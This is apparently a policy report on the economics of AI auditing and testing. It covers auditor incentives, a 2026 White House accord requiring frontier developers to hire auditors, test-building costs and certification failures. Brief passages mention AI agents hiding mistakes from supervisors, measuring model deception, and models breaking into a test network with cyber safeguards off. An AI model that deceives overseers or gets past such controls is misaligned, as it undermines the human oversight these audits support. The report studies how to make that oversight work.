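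Frontier AI seems closer to the two later models. Systems are complex, assessors' methods are immature enough that two honest teams could easily disagree, and few readers know how many assessments took place. One remedy from these models would still have the assessed company pay. Bolton and colleagues found that rating agencies behave much better if the issuer must pay before it learns the rating and the rating must be published whatever it is. An upfront fee removes the reward for a pleasing result, and compulsory publication prevents issuers from shopping for a better rating. Even with both rules, an assessor could still worry about losing next year's contract.

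### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that the auditee-pays model corrupts assessments, and that changing it helps, comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor measures a plant's air and water pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. The regulator approves the auditors, but each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own.

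Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with this scheme in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, of which they randomly chose 233 to audit under new rules. The rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
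- Independent engineers carried out back-checks, in which they returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust from a chimney), while independent measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

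Differences in skill are unlikely to explain this, because some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the same period. They reported more truthfully at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so official approval evidently did not keep them honest.

Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, which on a bell curve would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator learned how much they polluted, because it could order a plant to close.

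The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because random assignment, central payment, the adequate fee and the back-checks all started together at the same plants. The back-checks alone may have been enough, because they raised the chance of getting caught (q in the earlier formula), while random assignment and central payment cut F. Or auditors may have been inventing readings because plants paid too little for real ones, in which case the fee mattered most. The accuracy bonus came a year later, so comparing the two years gives an estimate of its effect, but other things may also have changed, including how well auditors understood the new system.

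In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists report a second experiment with the same regulator, in which they doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited a random group of plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists suggest that the regulator already knew where to find the most extreme polluters, and that the extra random visits mostly turned up minor violations. More inspections therefore don't necessarily reduce pollution, even when the plants don't pay for them.

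Gujarat also had some honest auditors before the reform. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same team found that auditors differed widely in quality, and that plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties. The better auditors also seemed to charge more, though that estimate was imprecise. Apparently, some plants valued an auditor's good reputation, but too few did to keep the whole market honest.

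AI assessors could copy random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but back-checks would be harder. Soot has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and an engineer can measure it again a few weeks later. Two teams that look for deception in a language model may use different methods, and the system may have changed between tests, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either team was lenient. Re-running a random sample of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the same model would be closer to a back-check.

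### Vehicle testers in New York

Gujarat's plants had reason to want a lenient auditor, but the experiment did not vary how many auditors they could choose from. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of having more choice in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers there must pass a test, but they choose the garage and pay it directly. The state restricts the price, so garages can't easily compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient.

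Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, as one would expect when drivers can easily go elsewhere next time. New garages appeared to use leniency to win customers.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car at inspection than to one that had failed it. This gives garages a strong incentive to be lenient, even if they never discuss it with anyone.

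The New York study is observational, so it can't rule out that garages in crowded areas differ in some other way. The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates because nobody re-tested the cars. The result also may not apply to customers who want rigour, since most drivers want only the certificate because the harm from their exhaust falls mainly on other people. Still, the results agree with the two later theories, and they give governments reason for caution about trying to improve AI assurance by increasing the number of firms that sell it. More assessors would relieve the shortage of expertise, but would also give a developer more assessors to try after a bad result.

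### The White House accord

The largest attempt so far to have frontier developers audited leaves the hiring to the developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

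- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

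On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to dates. Each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "hire" indicates that each company chooses its own auditor. The company presumably pays as well, since neither the statement nor Mascellino's account of the accord mentions a central fund or a government role in the choice.

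The auditor has to be independent and external, but the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune. The auditor reports its findings to the committee of the company's own board. Mascellino lists no duty to publish the report, a summary of it or the auditor's name, and the December statement adds none.

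Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the article discloses this. Readers don't have to trust Desai to accept the article's main criticism, because anyone can check whether a two-page document contains a definition. The proposed solution deserves more suspicion. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These are sensible ideas, but they would also favour established, accredited firms like Schellman over a small research group that might be better at finding faults in a model. Gujarat's approved auditors show that a qualification can be worth little when the client still chooses the auditor.

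All three kinds of bias could easily arise under the accord. It has only six signatories, so losing one as a client would seriously hurt any assessor that specialises in frontier models. A company could interview several firms and choose the one with the gentlest approach, without having to tell anyone about the others. By contrast, a company listed on an American stock exchange must publicly announce when it replaces its financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The accord also leaves the scope of the audit largely open. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement.

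The timetable makes a narrow first audit more likely. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, although only a few hundred people specialize in this work. Their minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors who are supposed to assess those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the committees may well meet before they have any audit results to review.

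When six rich companies look for scarce specialists in the same month, those specialists should have some power to insist on good terms. But the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, so a company that dislikes those terms can hire a general consultancy instead.

The board committee is the most promising part of the design. An auditor who reports to independent directors can bypass the managers who built the system, which makes it harder for managers to hide its findings. American law goes further for financial audits of listed companies, requiring a committee of independent directors to appoint the auditor and set its pay. A developer could adopt the same rule voluntarily. But directors answer to shareholders, so they have more reason to care about faults that could cost the company money than about harm to outsiders.

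The companies had a good deal of influence over these terms. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, proposed the accord to the president and then drafted it, according to reports cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Company leaders also know what is practical, and an accord they disliked might have attracted fewer signatures. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign even this one.

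The terms may become stricter. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include rules on who may audit them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in the accord that allows its steps to become law "over time". Brundage and colleagues had already suggested two suitable rules in January. One would set standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and the other would require disclosure of financial ties. They also called for urgent work on ways of paying auditors, such as pooled payment, that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

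For now, nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because they went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Under the accord, an honest audit goes to the board of the company that commissioned it. The board can act on the findings or do nothing, and the public may never learn what it did.

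## Why few firms invest in new testing tools

The auditors hired under the White House accord will have to examine models that may be only weeks old, and they may learn little from last year's tests. Someone has to build new tests and pay for them long before selling anything.

### A rule for when to invest

Suppose a small firm has an idea for testing whether AI agents hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. It needs engineers to write realistic tasks and experts to check them. Then it has to find developers who will pay, get access to their models, and recover its costs before the test stops being useful. Ignoring interest, it makes money only if

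a × n × m × T > F.

Here a is the chance that a developer grants enough access to run the test, n is the number of engagements the firm could sell each year, m is its revenue from each engagement minus the cost of doing the work, T is the number of years the test stays useful, and F is the cost of building the test.

In an illustrative case, a is 0.6, n is 6, m is £100,000, T is nine months and F is £2 million. The firm can expect to earn 0.6 × 6 × £100,000 × 0.75, or £270,000, and so to lose £1.73 million. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the firm to break even.

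| Quantity | Assumed value | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of access | 0.6 | Impossible, since certain access brings in only £450,000 |
| Engagements a year | 6 | About 44 |
| Margin on each | £100,000 | About £741,000 |
| Useful life | 0.75 years | About 5.6 years |
| Cost of building | £2 million | £270,000 |

The rule leaves out some benefits. A firm known for a good test may win other work, and a second version may cost less than the first. But the firm would need a lot of other work to close the gap in this example.

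Investments in other kinds of testing look much more profitable. Suppose a tool for finding bias in hiring software costs £500,000, and the firm can sell 40 engagements a year at a margin of £10,000 each, with a 90% chance of access and a useful life of four years. The tool would bring in an expected £1.44 million. It would have many potential buyers because many employers use hiring software, and it would stay useful because a fairness gap is the same quantity from one year to the next. The rule therefore predicts plenty of investment in tools for ordinary business systems and very little in tests of frontier models.

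### What a test costs to build

Few builders publish their budgets. One of the better public figures comes from *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a 2026 grant competition run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Each project had to deliver a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring) and a larger dataset, take 6 to 12 months and cost between £500,000 and £750,000. These limits don't show what projects actually spent, and they cover more than the benchmark. Even so, they suggest that £2 million is a high estimate for many tests. If a test cost £750,000, the firm in the example would still spend almost three times what it could expect to earn.

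Expert labour is a large part of the cost of developing a new test. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem they wrote that a leading model could not solve. Fifty problems at that rate would cost $375,000, not including the cost of checking the answers.

Interactive tests require developers to build environments, not just write questions. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation set up what amounts to a game studio to make ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games for AI agents. By January 2026, the foundation had spent six months on the project and was building hundreds of new game environments, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network for AI agents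 to attack. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that a security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Running a test costs much less than building one. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of $19,000 and $26,000 for running an earlier model through the benchmark's games in two different ways. Because nearly all of the spending comes up front, a builder needs many customers to spread it over.

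### Few customers, uncertain access and easy copying

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and some would rather use their own tests. Six engagements a year could cover every signatory of the White House accord. So a firm that builds testing tools can't make up for a low price by selling thousands of copies, as a software company might.

Developers also control access to their models, so a firm may build a test and then be unable to run it on the model it was meant for. Even the AI Security Institute, a government body, faces this risk because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute got its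 access back after 17 days. A delay of that length would use up 6% of a test's useful life if that life were nine months, but the larger problem is that nobody planning a test can know when access will next be withheld or for how long.

The risk of copying also discourages investment. If a firm publishes its test, rivals can run it without having paid to develop it, and competition will push the margin down. If the firm keeps the test secret, the developer that hired it may still learn enough to copy the test, because the developer's servers receive every question. The developer could then build its own version and never hire the firm again. Copyright covers the wording of the questions but not the idea behind them, and a patent would usually take longer to obtain than the test would stay useful.

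Poor access also makes new tests harder to design, as the UK government noted in its roadmap, so it hinders outside firms before they have a product to sell. Developers know what systems are coming and can test them without anyone's permission, so they have much stronger reasons to build tests than outside firms do.

### How quickly tests wear out

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. Its score, defined in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, so a model must learn efficiently as well as finish to score high. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and no frontier model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

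In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the test, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The test was thus useful for measuring the best models for about as long as it had taken to develop.

Those scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. With that interface, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Customers can therefore still use ARC-AGI-3 to compare models under identical conditions, but they can learn very little from it about the most a model can do with good supporting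 software.

The AI Security Institute's test network Zero Energy lasted even less time. The institute's previous network, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on it. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built a series of harder networks, including Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With the models' cyber safeguards turned off, GPT-6 Astra still broke in on all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. Constantin reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

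The Zero Energy network can still separate models that succeed on it from models that don't. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the institute expects to test other companies' models in future. The network's results also supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. But the network can no longer show how far the strongest models exceed the ability needed to succeed on it, which is what a buyer of frontier tests would most like to know.

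Owning several tests may not spread a builder's risk, because a single model release can make them all obsolete. One release did this to three tests in quite different fields. Alongside the ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

A test should stay useful for longer if it includes tasks that are too hard for current models. The security company Irregular divides its FrontierCyber tasks into four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard tasks from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved an elite task. Irregular had to pay for the elite tasks in advance, and at present they show only that both models fail.

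An audit's findings can go out of date faster than the test that produced them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That might help companies that build tests, since customers would have to come back more often.

### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

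An open test is easier to trust because anyone can check it for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, and these checks often find some. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked questions from one of the most widely used benchmarks and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. Among the virology questions it examined, 57% did.

But public test questions can end up in training data, which lets a model answer from memory. This is known as contamination. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular public set in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. The leading models showed little sign of contamination, so it can badly distort a comparison without explaining most of the progress in AI.

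The gap is wider on hacking tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Contamination may explain some of the difference, because the older flaws were public knowledge, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the new flaws made the test informative again, and whoever maintains it will have to keep adding more.

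Keeping test questions secret slows contamination, but outsiders then have to trust the builder, because they can't check whether the questions are sensible or whether the builder has shown them to a favoured customer. ARC Prize publishes example games, keeps others hidden, and certifies scores on the hidden ones. It has also announced donations from AI laboratories, which it said it would spend on ARC-AGI-3. Readers can therefore take this connection into account, which they couldn't do with the first FrontierMath scores.

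### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had supported the project.

According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

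The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The released model was different from the one in the announcement, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had helped to solve open problems in mathematics, which had no answers to leak, so outsiders can believe the company's recent scores without inside knowledge.

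But in December 2024, outsiders had no good way to rule that knowledge out. OpenAI had solved Epoch's investment problem by paying for the test, so Epoch no longer needed dozens of customers to cover the cost of building it. In return, OpenAI owned the questions, even though its own models were being tested on them. A better contract could have kept most of the benefit while requiring immediate disclosure and leaving a large share of the problems with Epoch from the start.

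### Why private returns fall short

An unprofitable test points to a market failure only if it would prevent more harm than it costs to build. Nobody should build the £2 million test if it would prevent only £1 million of harm, but if it would prevent £5 million, society loses £3 million when the firm sensibly decides not to build it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why this second situation is common in research. Once someone makes a discovery, others can use it at almost no extra cost. It would be best if everyone could use it for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing. If the discoverer charges for it, some people who would have benefited go without.

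Arrow also argued that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A developer considering a new test will want to see some of the tasks, and that may be enough for its own staff to write similar ones. Research is also risky, and inventors can't easily insure against failure, because full insurance would remove their reason to work hard. Arrow concluded that private firms would invest too little in research, especially basic research.

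There is good evidence for this in the wider economy. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) studied American companies and estimated that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company doing it. They allowed for the opposite problem, in which a firm's research mostly takes business from its rivals. Something like this can happen with AI tests when three firms build similar bias checkers and learn little that is new.

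Nobody has made the same estimate for AI testing. Frontier Economics lists research support as one of five kinds of policy that could help the British market, but gives no figure for how many worthwhile tests are never built.

### Postponed duties in the EU

A firm can also invest too early, by building a tool for a legal duty that lawmakers then postpone. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The main group of duties was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

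Suppose a firm spends £700,000 on a tool and expects it to earn £300,000 a year for three years before it needs replacing. The firm would make a profit of £200,000. If a deadline is postponed and customers wait 16 months to buy while the tool ages, it earns only £500,000 and the firm loses £200,000. With these figures, a firm that thinks a postponement is more likely than not will decide against building the tool. A postponement can also discourage investment after it ends, because it gives firms less reason to believe the next deadline.

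Legislators had a reason to wait, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready when the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025. A tool built before the standards exist may measure the wrong thing. The number of sales at risk is also uncertain. Most companies selling high-risk systems are allowed to assess themselves, so the duties would create more demand for testing software than for outside audits. The postponement has plausibly delayed investment, but so far the argument is based on this kind of reasoning rather than on a count of cancelled projects.

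### Grants and the £11 million fund

A grant that pays a share s of the cost changes the rule to

a × n × m × T > (1 − s) × F.

In the £2 million example, the grant would have to cover at least 86.5% of the cost. Innovate UK covers up to 70% for small firms, so this firm would still pay £600,000 and expect to earn only £270,000. If the test cost £750,000, the firm would pay £225,000 with the same 70% grant, and the project would be worthwhile. A medium-sized firm, which can claim only 60%, would pay £300,000 and still lose money.

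Innovate UK handles the publication problem sensibly by requiring winners to release a working benchmark that others can use, while letting them sell licences to the full dataset. Other conditions make the scheme less useful for safety testing. It covers health and advanced materials, and it exists partly to supply data for training new models. It also rejects applicants who can't estimate the size of their market or explain how they will defend their position in it. That rules out the tests most affected by the problem Arrow described, which help everyone but earn their builder almost nothing. The agency told applicants they might have a 10% chance of success.

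The government's main promise on assurance is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. It announced the fund in September 2025 and said applications would open in spring 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. The OECD's entry on the scheme, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated on 28 July, still describes the spending in the future tense and names no winners. Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026) records a minister's answer in March to a parliamentary question about support for assurance start-ups. The minister mentioned a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision, but not the fund.

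If the fund covered the whole cost, it could pay for five tests at £2 million each, or 14 at £750,000. Several of the five could be out of date within a year. The fund would probably achieve more by paying for methods that still work when the model changes, such as better ways of measuring deception, and for replacing the tasks regularly.

One smaller scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, awarded more than £500,000 to four teams, which developed ways of auditing AI for bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and anyone can now use the results. Another, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for tools, evaluations and safety measures. Its largest grant is less than half the size of the smallest project Innovate UK would consider, so it is better suited to trying out an idea than to building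 a finished test.

### Prizes and promises to buy

Most of the prize money in this field goes to people who beat tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $850,000, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%. One of its interim awards, totaling $37,500, went to the best open-source entries so far. These prizes encourage research and draw attention to the test, but they don't fund new tests and may make the current one obsolete sooner.

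In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A question qualified only if leading models answered it incorrectly. Questions with wrong official answers easily meet this condition, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, later estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers had experts review a similar group of questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. A prize for tests has to reward something closer to what buyers want, such as finding faults that the judges have planted in a model.

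A prize also leaves the risk with the test builders. If ten equally good teams compete for £1 million, each can expect to win £100,000 on average, which won't pay for much test development. Large firms can afford that risk more easily than small ones.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. In the best-known example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses in return for a low price later. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that these vaccines spread faster in the eligible countries than rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, though the comparison lacked a proper control group. The manufacturers had already nearly finished developing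 the vaccines, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention.

For the £2 million test, a government could promise to buy 20 engagements at a margin of £100,000 each. The builder would then have a reason to start, and taxpayers would pay nothing if the builder failed. But the promise would achieve little if developers could still refuse access, so it would need to come with a right to test their models. The required standard would also have to rise as models improve, so it would be safer to pay for performance on the date of each test. A contract signed in April for a network that defeats the best current model could have been fulfilled by delivering Zero Energy, which defeated the best model only until OpenAI's next models arrived.

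Britain already runs a similar scheme for AI in general. It has £180 million to buy new technology from British companies, which keep their intellectual property (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). The government presented the first two awards as ways to strengthen defence and cut government costs. It could use the same method to buy tests, and a second round opens on 7 December.

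### Sharing the common parts

Much of the cost of a test goes on software that isn't specific to what is being tested, such as programs that send tasks to a model, record what it does and calculate a score. The AI Security Institute gives away a framework for this called Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent assessors already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the industry standard and significantly reduce costs for new firms if the government keeps supporting it. They also want the AI Security Institute to help define what public bodies should buy from assessors, which would increase the number of assessments commissioned.

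Shared software lowers the cost of building tests without giving any developer control over the questions. It also makes copying easier, since a rival with the same framework can start sooner. But it does little to reduce the cost of the expensive parts, because someone still has to write good tasks, check the answers and find people to try them.

Assessors could also build whole tests together, but splitting the cost doesn't reduce their combined loss if they also have to split the same earnings. Eight firms sharing a £2 million bill would pay £250,000 each. If the same six developers are the only customers, the eight firms would also have to share the expected earnings of £270,000, so together they would lose as much as one firm would have lost alone. A consortium helps when its members can use the test in different markets, or when it stops them from each building the same test.

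### Can AI agents make tests cheap?

These arguments may be out of date if AI can now build testing tools. Language models have written usable test questions for years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used them to generate 154 sets of questions, and human checkers mostly agreed that the questions were relevant and correctly labelled. Today's agents can also write the surrounding software, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a person a day or more.

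Agents would have to cut costs by a very large amount for the firm in the example to break even. If they could do half of the £2 million of work at a tenth of the price, the total would fall to £1.1 million, still four times what the firm can expect to earn. Checking is harder to hand over to agents. If the same kind of model writes, takes and marks a test, it may miss the same problems at all three stages, much as METR's AI assistants often adopted the agents' point of view. Comparisons with human performance still need humans, and the developer controls how long it takes to negotiate access to an unreleased model.

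But agents might also make it affordable to keep a test up to date. If they cut the cost of the first version to £300,000 and of a fresh set of tasks every nine months to £100,000, the firm loses £30,000 on the first version and makes £170,000 on the second, which puts it £140,000 ahead after eighteen months. It would then depend on selling new tasks regularly, much as the rebuilt ExploitBench depends on new security flaws.

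But rivals can use the same agents. If one of them takes half the engagements, the firm earns £135,000 from each version and needs about four and a half years to recover its costs. Developers can also use agents to generate thousands of similar tasks and train their next model on them, so a new version might last much less than nine months.

The example of Zero Energy suggests that the hardest tests are still expensive to build. Even the AI Security Institute, with its large staff and early access to some of the best models in the world, needed five months and outside help. Building costs have probably fallen most for large sets of short questions that a computer can mark, which were already the easiest tests to fund.

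## Certification markets where checks were weak

AI assurance is too young to have much of a record, but certifiers in other industries have been passing bad products for decades. Some could not detect the faults, while others could have but had little reason to look. Most of the well-documented scandals involve both problems.

| What needed checking | Who knew of the fault | Who chose and paid the checker | Who bore most of the loss | Main weakness |
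|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites with privacy seals | The website | The website | Its visitors | Incentive |
| IT products | The vendor, if anyone | The vendor | Buyers and users | Incentive, through narrow scope |
| Mortgage securities | The banks and, in part, the rating agencies | The banks | Investors, then the wider economy | Incentive |
| Breast implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Patients | Both |
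| The Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Nobody hired the regulator, but Boeing's own staff did much of the checking | Passengers and crew | Information, then incentive |

### Online privacy seals

In the late 1990s, American websites began to display seals from organisations such as TRUSTe as a sign that they handled personal data responsibly. Websites applied and paid for the seals themselves, eventually up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

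A trust seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this was true of about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site, entered a fresh email address in every form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also used a virtual computer to install the programs each site offered and look for spyware.

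| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About one in 264 untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with one in 591 trustworthy sites, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less on seeing it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

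However, SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because if dubious sites gain the most from a seal, they will apply in greater numbers, and a process that rejects 12% of applicants may still certify most of the dubious ones.

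TRUSTe could have gotten the information it needed to identify bad sites through automated visits, as SiteAdvisor had done from outside. Instead, it relied on websites' own statements and complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It would have lost a fee each time it refused or revoked a certificate.

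The seal's quality also declined over time. By SiteAdvisor's measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all members, whereas the 5.4% covers only popular sites. Edelman judged the old members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate. It fits the explanation that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less reputable sites then paid to use it while visitors were slow to notice the change.

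A rival, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more carefully and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that stricter checks produced a better seal. The programme issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants. Its maximum fee was similar to TRUSTe's, but approval took longer, and probably few visitors knew which seal was harder to get.

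In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual re-checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, about a year's fees from 25 websites at its top rate. TRUSTe's privacy seals are a reasonable guide to what might happen with certificates for a chatbot's public behaviour, which anyone can test by using it, but a poor guide for hidden objectives or unreleased models, which no automated visitor could examine.

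### IT security and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The vendor hires and pays a licensed laboratory. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other member countries recognise.

The laboratory checks the product against a "security target", the vendor's description of the threats the product resists and the conditions in which customers will use it. The certificate gives an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory looked harder for departures from the target, not that the target covers more threats. A vendor can therefore earn a respectable level for resisting attacks that few customers worry about.

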